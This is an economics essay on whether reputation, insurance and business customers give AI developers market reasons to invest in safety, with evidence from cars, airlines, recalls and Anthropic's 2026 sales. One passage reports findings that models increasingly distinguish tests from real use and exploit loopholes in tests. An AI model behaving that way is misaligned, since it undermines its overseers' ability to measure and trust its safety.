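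A buyer often can't tell a good product from a bad one until after paying for it, so a seller can cut quality, save money and keep charging the old price until buyers notice. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that the hope of repeat business prevents this only if the price is far enough above cost. A seller that makes no extra profit on its sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so the threat of losing them doesn't deter it from cheating. If it does make extra profit, it stays honest when the future extra profit it would lose by cheating is worth more to it than the money it would save.

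The same reasoning explains why buyers might trust a firm that advertises heavily. The firm can't get the money back if its customers leave, so the spending is a sign that it expects to keep them.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) works out how large the extra profit must be. In the simplest version of the model, a new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn that the products are good. The higher price it charges later repays that early loss with interest.

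Suppose a good product costs $100 to make and the worst one on the market costs $60. If buyers notice quality after a year and the interest rate is 10%, the good product has to sell for $104, a premium of $4 over its cost. A firm that cheats saves $40 once and then loses $4 a year forever, a loss worth $40 today. If buyers need five years to notice, the firm can cheat for longer, and the premium has to rise to about $24. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium. If the law bans anything that costs less than $80 to make, cheating saves only $20, and a premium of $2 is enough.

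*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. A seller that must choose its quality once and for all chooses a lower quality than it would if buyers could see the quality before buying.

### A test for when honesty pays

A similar calculation shows which precautions a developer would keep to protect its reputation. Suppose a developer earns an extra profit of m a year, its reputation premium, for as long as customers trust it. Skimping on a precaution would save it k a year, but somebody would expose it at an average rate of d a year, and the extra profit would then end. The developer's discount rate is r.

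If the developer is honest, its premium is worth

m / r

If it skimps, it earns m + k a year, but exposure could end that income at any time. This has the same effect on the value as adding d to the discount rate, so skimping is worth

(m + k) / (r + d)

Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

k ≤ m × d / r

The table shows the result for a developer with a premium of $10 million a year and a discount rate of 10%.

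| Exposure rate per year | Average time until exposure | Largest yearly saving that reputation deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | $50 million |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $10 million |
| 0.01 | 100 years | $1 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | $0.1 million |

The first row could describe a safeguard against leaking customers' files. A developer that neglected it would probably have an embarrassing leak within a couple of years, so neglect would be worthwhile only if it saved an enormous amount. The last row could describe a safeguard against a rare catastrophe. If nothing but the catastrophe itself would reveal the neglect, a developer that cared only about profit would drop any such safeguard that cost more than $100,000 a year.

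The best commercial argument for outside audits is that they can expose neglect before an accident does. If an inspector would catch the neglect after ten years on average, the limit in the last row would rise from $0.1 million to $10 million, even though the catastrophe would be no more likely.

A race weakens reputation. A developer that thinks the next two or three years will decide everything cares less about later profits, so it acts as if it had a high discount rate. At a discount rate of 50%, the limit in the first row falls from $50 million to $10 million. Fast growth strengthens reputation because it makes future trust more valuable relative to present savings.

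The test assumes all customers leave when they learn the truth. If exposure costs the developer only a fraction of its premium, the limit shrinks to the same fraction of its original value. This matters a lot for public safety, because customers who have lost nothing themselves may stay.

### Products that buyers cannot judge even after use

The hardest cases are what Michael Darby and Edi Karni named credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can't judge the quality of these goods, at least not cheaply, even after using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't tell whether the surgeon's advice was honest. Darby and Karni argued that some fraud will persist in such markets because checking is expensive, and that eliminating it all would cost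 more than it was worth.

Many products fall between a credence good and one that buyers can judge as soon as they use it. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who get only a rough idea of quality from using a product. Better firms still have more customers, since fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and more newcomers arrive through word of mouth. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* adds that a few discerning buyers can keep a seller honest if the seller wants to keep their business. A bank with its own security team might therefore protect the small firms that use the same AI model, but only from the flaws that banks look for.

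Buyers can judge some qualities of an AI model quickly, some slowly, and some almost never. A programmer knows within minutes whether code the model wrote runs. A company may need months to learn how often the model gives its customers wrong answers. Hardly any customer will ever learn whether the model's safeguards would stop a competent terrorist, because hardly any will try to use the model for an attack.

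The surgeon in Darby and Karni's example knows the truth, but an AI developer may not know how safe its own product is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Even an honest developer can't prove its product's safety to a buyer if it can't measure that safety.

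Disclosure could help if somebody checked it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus that covers them. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gives them a reason to be accurate. A prospectus for the public would need something similar, or readers would have to take it on trust.

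### Cars: Ford, Volvo and the law

Seat belts mostly protect the people who pay for them, so safety should be relatively easy to sell in cars. Ford tried in the 1956 model year. It gave every car stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to crush the driver's chest, offered seat belts and padded dashboards as extras, and advertised all of this heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford anyway, and for years carmakers repeated that "safety doesn't sell".

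The sales figures give the joke only mixed support. By new registrations, Chevrolet's lead grew from about 67,000 cars in 1955 to about 190,000 in 1956. By the number of cars built in each model year, its lead shrank from about 250,000 to about 160,000. Chevrolet had also restyled its car more than Ford had. About one Ford buyer in seven ordered the belts, which isn't bad for a new extra. A campaign of about a year is also a poor test of reputation, which takes longer to build.

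Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the patent, and spent decades building a reputation for safety. Some buyers paid for that, but not many. In the mid-1980s, when the brand was doing well in America, it sold about one in every hundred new cars there. Volvo showed that a careful firm could survive and even prosper, but it did so with a small share of the market.

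Buyers can undervalue even a precaution that protects their own lives. Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, and from 1968 federal standards required seat belts in new cars from every manufacturer. Although the belts were already paid for, only about 11% of American drivers wore them in 1982. States began requiring drivers to wear them at the end of 1984, and by 1987 about 42% did.

Buyers sometimes pay extra to protect themselves with a product that makes other people less safe, such as a large vehicle. People in a pickup or sport utility vehicle are more likely to survive a collision, but they are also more likely to kill whoever they hit. Michelle White compared the two effects in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), using data on crashes between vehicles of different sizes. She estimated that for every fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3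 additional fatal crashes involve other people.

An AI customer could do something similar without meaning to. A company might prefer a model that is very good at defending its network, and that model might also be very good at attacking other networks.

### Airlines: what a crash costs the company

Plane crashes are widely publicized, so a careless airline should lose business quickly. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman measured this penalty for serious accidents on U.S. airlines between 1960 and 1985. They compared each airline's share price after an accident with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements, and checked whether passenger numbers fell.

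The airlines' shares fell by only about 1% on average. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares and routes, passengers hardly reacted. There are signs of a larger reaction after 1978, but too little data to confirm it.

An airline worth $1 billion would lose about $10 million at that rate. If the crash killed 100 people and society valued each life at just $1 million, the deaths alone would cost ten times as much. Insurance pays much of the compensation, which is one reason shareholders lose so little.

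Reputation can be a weak incentive for safety. If skimping on maintenance caused one extra crash every ten years, and each crash cost an airline 1% of its $1 billion value, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. An airline that cared only about its share price would skimp if doing so saved more than that, and maintenance at a large airline costs far more than $1 million a year.

The average, though, combines crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that weren't. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated the two in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), and found that shares fell by about 2% when the airline was at fault and hardly moved when it wasn't. Investors could tell the difference because public investigators work out what caused each crash. Without them, a careful but unlucky airline would look the same as a careless one.

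Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined whether the profits of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 predicted their later safety records. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. The test predicts this, because an airline with little future profit to lose has a small m. The same pattern would appear if struggling airlines simply couldn't afford good maintenance. Either way, a market that leaves firms with thin profits may get less safety from them.

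Regulation accounted for much of airline safety throughout this period. The 1978 reform freed fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to license pilots, certify aircraft and set maintenance rules. Accident rates kept falling after the reform while airlines competed on price under these minimum safety standards, so the record provides little evidence of what price competition would have done without them.

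ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, shows how the two forces combine. One of its planes crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, and regulators grounded the airline the following month. It flew again that autumn, but its name had become such a liability that in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took AirTran's name.

### Recalls of cars and drugs

A recall can reveal a defect before it causes a disaster. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied how share prices responded to drug recalls from 1974 to 1982 and to recalls by the big American carmakers from 1967 to 1981. As in the airline study, they compared the change in each company's share price with the change predicted from the market as a whole.

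Companies that recalled drugs lost about 6% of their value on average, and companies that recalled cars lost a smaller share. In both industries, shareholders lost much more than the company would spend on repairing or destroying the faulty products, so investors seem to have also expected lost sales, lawsuits or new rules. Companies that made competing products lost value too.

The result for drugs has held up better than the one for cars. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and corrected errors in the data. They found little evidence that the recalls had hurt shareholders of the carmaker or of its competitors. Car recalls are common and often minor, so investors may have learned to ignore them.

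Drug safety is close to a credence good, since a patient who gets worse usually can't tell whether the illness or the medicine is the cause. Buyers could punish drug companies only because doctors, researchers and the Food and Drug Administration had found the problem. American car recalls also depended on a federal agency that collected complaints and could force a carmaker to act. In the test, these agencies raised d. AI has few equivalents, and most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from the company that sells it.

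### What business customers would pay an AI provider to do

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement as one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents. For instance, the travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

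The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost of producing one unit is

a + b / S^β

Here S is the total amount of useful safety training, b is how much accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly training makes them rarer. The remaining costs are a. The firm aims for

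S = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a training example and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. If the provider has done less than this amount of training, the firm makes up the difference. If the provider has done more, the firm does none.

Competition makes the firms want more safety than would maximise their combined profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would be best for all the firms together. This supports Daniela Amodei's view that business customers push developers towards safer products.

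More competition doesn't always mean more safety, because adding firms also lowers each one's sales and gives it less reason to pay for training. Tsoy finds that firms aim for less training as their number rises. But the provider does more training when it has more customers, because the same work helps all of them.

The provider has a different problem. It bargains with one customer at a time and gets only part of the value its safety work creates. Suppose it charges by subscription, has half of the bargaining power, and produces training examples that become less useful to customers at a rate set by a transfer parameter of 0.5. If customers also do some training themselves, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. Customers would gladly pay for the rest if they could act as a group, but they don't when each negotiates separately.

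In this example, the customers fill the gap, so their chatbots end up just as safe. But money is wasted because five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. Underinvestment does reduce safety when customers do no training and rely on the provider for everything. Small firms that buy a finished AI product are probably in this position.

Tsoy also examines regulation. A minimum standard for the provider or the firms never lowers the total amount of safety training, but a very strict one could make the product unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market. Fines work by raising b, and subsidies work by making training cheaper.

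The model covers only small, frequent errors that more data can reduce, not catastrophic risk. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI less useful, so it can't represent a refusal that annoys a biologist or a release delayed by three months. It has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition among developers would help or hurt.

Its formula still gives some idea of what happens when the harm falls on strangers. The firm counts only its own losses in b. Suppose 99% of the damage from one kind of accident falls on people who aren't customers and whom the firm never has to compensate. Then b is a hundredth of what it would be if the firm paid for all of the damage, and with β equal to 1, the firm wants only a tenth as much training against that accident. If the firm bears none of the damage, it wants no training against that accident.

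### When one developer's accident hurts the others

Buyers and regulators don't always distinguish between a careless company and its competitors, as the drug recalls suggest. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors an incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and new regulation, even if Anthropic's own models weren't involved.

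This kind of shared reputation reduces the value of being careful. Suppose that rivals' carelessness creates a chance h each year of an accident that would end every developer's premium. An honest developer's premium is then worth m / (r + h), and the largest saving that reputation deters falls to

m × d / (r + h)

With a premium of $10 million, a discount rate of 10% and an exposure rate of 0.5, raising h from 0 to 0.1 cuts the limit from $50 million to $25 million. The limit falls because a developer that expects someone else to ruin the industry's reputation has less reason to protect its own.

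Shared reputation also gives companies a motive to police each other, and the American nuclear industry is the best-known example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants realised that another accident anywhere could shut all of them down. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute rated the plants and announced the ratings to the assembled chief executives, who disliked coming last in front of their peers.

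Embarrassment did not always work. The industry's own institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. Change came only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found in 1987 that operators there had been sleeping on duty and used its power to order the plant to shut down. The company's top executives left soon afterwards.

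AI developers have some of the same motives as the nuclear companies, and they have promised under the White House accord to meet regularly about safety standards. But most American power companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant improve. Frontier developers sell to the same buyers, and a rival's engineers could learn what made an unreleased model better by inspecting it.

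In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews economic research on reputation and finds that it becomes a weaker incentive as competition increases, whether or not companies share a reputation. A company has a smaller premium to lose when it has more rivals or when their products are more like its own. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain a few developers with distinctive products more effectively than many developers with similar ones.

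### What insurance can add

Insurance could in principle solve the problem in the last row of the reputation table. An insurer that covers a rare disaster charges for it every year, so if it charges careless companies more, they pay the difference long before any disaster happens. Suppose that dropping a precaution adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. An insurer that covered all of it would have to raise the premium by about $100 million a year. At the same odds, reputation alone deterred a company from dropping the precaution only if doing so saved no more than $100,000.

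American car insurers paid for a research institute that publishes crash ratings, which helped buyers judge a car's safety when they couldn't have done so themselves. Trout argues that buyers have reason to believe an insurer's verdict on a product, because the insurer loses money if the verdict is wrong. But insurance can also reduce safety, because a company that no longer pays for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer monitors the companies it covers closely enough to make up for that.

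Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers already put some pressure on companies to avoid accidents that hurt customers. Insurance can do little about deliberate attacks by the insured company, which insurers don't cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it follows from the same gap between private and public safety that appears in the car and airline evidence.

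The insurance market is far from filling this gap, judging by Anthropic's prospectus. The company said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that insurers might lack the expertise and the money to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers can't offer lower premiums for precautions unless they can judge which ones work.

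Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. If most of these went to customers, as seems likely, they give Anthropic a strong reason to prevent the failures they cover, but a stranger whom the model harms has no such contract.

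The amount of cover determines how much an insurer can influence a developer. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, a policy that paid out at most $1 billion would raise the premium by only $1 million a year, about a hundredth of what full cover would cost. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the damage it causes. A developer in that position has little reason to buy more cover than it could lose. If it is worth $50 billion and causes $100 billion of damage, bankruptcy protects it from the second $50 billion, so insuring that part would benefit the victims rather than the developer.

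A legal requirement to buy insurance would remove that choice. Trout cites research on oil and gas drilling which found that companies take more risks when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, and that compulsory insurance can improve matters. For frontier AI, he proposes a requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to set up one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Each developer would then have money at stake in the others' precautions and a contractual right, through the insurer, to inspect them. He doesn't expect this to happen without government action. Even a specialised insurer would have to estimate the odds of events that have never occurred, and it could hold only a limited amount of money to pay for them.

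## What business customers reward in an AI supplier

Business customers have more reason than most buyers to pay for a careful AI supplier. A leak or a wrong answer costs them money, and the larger ones employ people who can test a model before the company buys it. Anthropic is the leading counterexample to the claim that markets select against careful developers, because it sells mainly to businesses and its sales have grown enormously while it has kept the strongest public reputation for caution. But this is evidence against the claim only if businesses bought because of the caution, and they may have bought because Anthropic's programming tools are very good.

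### How fast Anthropic has grown

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third.

According to the research firm Sacra, which used the same filing, customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of that period's revenue. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of sales.

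Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue for the nine months was about thirteen times the previous year's. If the two figures are comparable, roughly 70% of the revenue came from existing customers, who could judge Claude by months of use instead of by Anthropic's reputation.

These figures cover only Anthropic, so its market share has to come from another source. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their spending among developers, most recently in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), for which it surveyed 495 American decision-makers in late 2025. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, so a rising share for Anthropic makes Menlo's investment look better. According to Kahn, OpenAI disputed Menlo's 2025 figures and pointed out that it had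 more than a million business customers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported over seven million workplace seats.

Ramp, which sells company cards and bill-payment software, instead counts how many businesses on its platform pay each developer. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the data as anonymised payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. The results for late 2025 and early 2026 come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), the May figures from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), and the August figures from Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026).

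| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo: share of enterprise use | Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% |
| Menlo: share of enterprise API spending | Late 2025 | 40% | 27% |
| Menlo: share of enterprise API spending | 2026 | 55% | 31% |
| Ramp: share of businesses that pay the developer | October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| Ramp: same | January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| Ramp: same | April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
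| Ramp: same, probably by a new method | May 2026 | 41% | 39% |
| Ramp: same, probably by a new method | August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |

Ramp changed its method in mid-2026 to track suppliers better. That probably explains why OpenAI's figure jumps by almost seven points between April and May, so the last two rows shouldn't be compared with the earlier ones. Ramp also counts a firm that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends $20 million. As Marshall notes, its data misses large companies that use other payment providers.

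A business can pay both developers. Between October and April, Anthropic's figure rose by about 20 points and OpenAI's fell by 3.5, so most of Anthropic's new customers had probably not left OpenAI. Selection in such a market can shrink a developer's share even as its sales grow. According to Menlo, Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year when total business spending on AI grew more than fivefold. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled.

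By September 2026, which company led depended on the measure. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the models they choose, recorded more weekly spending on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Marshall also reports a VentureBeat survey that asked 162 organisations to name their main platform for running AI agents; 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. But the respondents had volunteered, and an earlier wave of the survey had put Anthropic first. Anthropic's exact share is uncertain, though nobody disputes that it has grown very fast.

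### The case that caution sells

Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". He also thinks selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to make their money from advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive.

Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Customers in finance and health care pushed hardest.

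Anthropic made a similar case to investors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, the company presents Claude in its prospectus as a model built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. It also lists reasons a business might hesitate to adopt Claude. These include failures that hurt the customer, such as wrong answers that sound confident, changing limits on use, and the retirement of models that customers have built their work around.

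Around the end of 2025, the technology news site VentureBeat argued that businesses preferred Claude because it was more predictable than its rivals, not because it was smarter. It described reliability as a by-product of safety work. When Anthropic tests a model, it monitors about 10 million features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception or flattery. VentureBeat argued that this monitoring also catches inconsistent behaviour.

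VentureBeat's strongest evidence comes from GitLab, which makes software for programmers. GitLab tested Claude and thought it was unusually good at limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". VentureBeat also cites Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers. Patel said Anthropic put much more weight on safety and security than other suppliers did, and that this mattered a great deal to a security company.

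This is decent evidence that some buyers noticed Anthropic's caution and liked it, but weaker evidence that caution won the sale. All of these companies had chosen Claude or wanted it, and a fair test would also include companies that considered Claude and bought another model. GitLab and Palo Alto Networks also make software, so they have a strong interest in how well a model writes code. Palo Alto Networks reported developing features 20% to 30% faster with Claude, which would be a good reason to buy it even if Anthropic were careless.

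Claude's predictability may not have lasted. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for keeping Claude's behaviour consistent from one version to the next, but by October 2026 Mowshowitz was writing that people had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

Anthropic owes much of its growth to a programming tool. That makes it hard to believe the branding writer andjelicaaa, who claims in the newsletter *The Sociology of Business* that the company never competed on products or features, only on trust.

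### The case that coding ability sells

Claude Code, first released by Anthropic in February 2025, is an AI agent that plans, writes and tests software. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest cause of the company's growth and says that by February 2026 it was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures. Of that, $24 billion went to the AI developers' own coding agents, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies split 70% of the market, with one far ahead. The leader is presumably Anthropic, since Menlo put its share of the coding market at 54% in December 2025, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend under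 $75 a month on average.

Anthropic seems to do best where its models are strongest, which suggests that trust in the company isn't the main reason businesses choose it. If it were, Anthropic should do about equally well in every kind of work. At the end of 2025, Menlo estimated its share at 54% of coding but only 40% of all API spending. If, for illustration, coding made up half of API spending, OpenAI would have led in the other half with 33%, compared with 26% for Anthropic.

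Companies that use several AI suppliers offer a better comparison, because each company has the same attitude to risk in all its choices. Kahn describes three. Figma chose Claude for a product that writes code but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better and switched that work to it. IBM combined Claude with other models, and its chief commercial officer, Rob Thomas, said that a product built on Claude alone would probably have been too expensive. Each company seems to have chosen models to suit the task and the price.

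Demand also follows new models closely. Menlo reports that traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's reputation for caution can't have changed that much in a week. Menlo's summary of its data, "money follows capability", carries some weight because Menlo invests in Anthropic and could just as easily have credited the company's safety work.

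Anthropic's reputation for caution could still have helped it grow by attracting talented researchers. Many of its researchers joined because of its safety mission, and some of them presumably made its models better at coding. But a rival with equally good engineers and no such mission could win the same customers.

### What buyers say they want

The survey evidence is more mixed. For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had switched to a new language model and allowed them to give several reasons.

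| Reason for moving to a new model | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% |

The four answers are too close together for their order to mean much. The first answer combines a customer's wish to keep its files private with any concern about catastrophes, and most respondents probably had the files in mind. People may also give a more respectable reason than their actual reason for buying. Friedman's warning about asking businesspeople for their motives applies here too.

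Later sources rank customers' concerns differently but name similar ones. In August 2026, Begeek reported from Ramp's data that companies readily change models depending on performance, price and limits on what they can do with their data. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* gives costs and trust as examples of what matters to business buyers. In VentureBeat's August survey, 28% of the 169 respondents said their main worry about letting a model supplier control their AI agents was inflexibility across models and tools. Another 16% named being locked in to one supplier. Both groups wanted to be able to leave, which limits the loyalty any supplier can expect.

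It is unclear how often business customers actually leave their AI supplier. In a Menlo survey of about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already used. Sacra reports that many companies keep accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spending can therefore shift without anyone cancelling a contract, which may reconcile the survey with Ramp's description of customers as quick to switch.

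Procurement staff, who check suppliers before a company signs, ask more specific questions. VentureBeat suggests five topics for buyers of AI:

- how a model's behaviour changes between versions, and how long old features will last
- whether the model runs on the cloud services the company already uses
- whether the supplier has the documents needed for compliance
- whether it provides staff to help with installation
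- where the data goes and who controls it.

The third topic comes closest to public safety. Anthropic published 153 pages about the testing of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI published 60 about GPT-5. According to VentureBeat, the longer document makes a sale easier. These documents usually report tests for dangerous abilities, so a buyer who demands a thorough document gives developers a reason to run those tests. But the buyer mainly needs a document that satisfies its lawyers, and doesn't need good results on the tests for biological weapons.

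Formal checklists are similar. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *AI Controls Matrix*, which lists 243 controls under 18 headings. Seventeen of the headings come from its older list for ordinary cloud software and cover topics such as encryption, access and staff. The new heading covers the security of the model itself. A supplier could probably score well on the matrix without a credible plan for losing control of a model.

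### When data protection and public safety conflict

Business buyers clearly value data protection, and they value dependable output at least where errors cost them money. A developer can satisfy both preferences without working to prevent catastrophes, and the demand for data protection can even make catastrophes harder to prevent.

Some businesses won't accept the data retention policy for Anthropic's strongest models. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) had reported in August that Fable was selling less well than expected.

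If Fable's retention rule serves the same purpose as the one for Mythos, Anthropic lost sales over a precaution meant to protect the public, because customers wanted to protect their own secrets. Nobody has published the size of the loss, and Mowshowitz gives at least as much weight to the quality of the models. Anthropic's plan to run the misuse checks inside customers' own systems would remove much of the conflict.

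Some customers want less caution. Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms had supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Breaking commercial terms is not necessarily dangerous, since it could include reselling access without permission. But a company that enforces its rules strictly loses some of this revenue, and a rival with looser rules can win it.

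### Do sales follow reliability?

If businesses pay for dependable answers, the developer whose models fabricate the fewest answers should gain customers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one part of dependability with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

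Artificial Analysis published these results in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
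| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |

A law firm might well prefer a model that answers fewer questions correctly if it also gives far fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives 200 wrong answers without warning and leaves 200 unanswered. A second model that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives only 20 wrong answers, although it leaves 480 questions unanswered.

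Sales don't follow this ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of business API spending in Menlo's latest figures, and Google took 9%. The results also give reason to doubt that Claude wins customers because it rarely makes things up. Opus 5.5 guessed only somewhat less often than OpenAI's model and more than four times as often as either of Google's models.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the reliability explanation. Menlo's spending figures stop in September, so they reflect what customers thought of earlier models. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and some of the customers Google lost over the following year may have noticed. Most businesses also connect a model to their own documents or to a search engine, so its memory for facts matters less.

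Another explanation is that programmers can run code to see whether it works, so a wrong guess often wastes only a few minutes. Menlo thinks companies spend the most on AI agents in areas such as coding partly because they can check the results. If so, the largest group of buyers has the least need for a model that will answer "I don't know". Buyers in law or medicine need such a model more, so they would be the first group to check for a shift towards Google in 2027.

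### How to tell trust from capability

Three observations would help to separate the two explanations.

| Observation | If businesses pay for a careful supplier | If they pay for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of equally capable models | The careful supplier charges more and keeps its customers | Prices converge |
| Sales after bad safety news about one supplier | Customers leave it | Customers stay unless the product got worse |
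| Sales after a supplier weakens its safety commitments | Growth slows | Growth continues |

A price premium is the most direct test of whether customers reward trustworthiness, because reputation can restrain a profit-seeking seller only if being trusted earns it extra profit. Anthropic charged considerably more than its rivals at the end of 2025, according to Kahn, but Claude was also ahead on most coding tests, and businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy. Customers could therefore have been paying for better performance rather than for trust.

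Rivals caught up during 2026, which made the test more informative. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as one would expect if the premium depended on being ahead. But that was only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic still charged most of its earlier price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Anthropic may be able to take that line because customers trust it, or because switching would be a nuisance.

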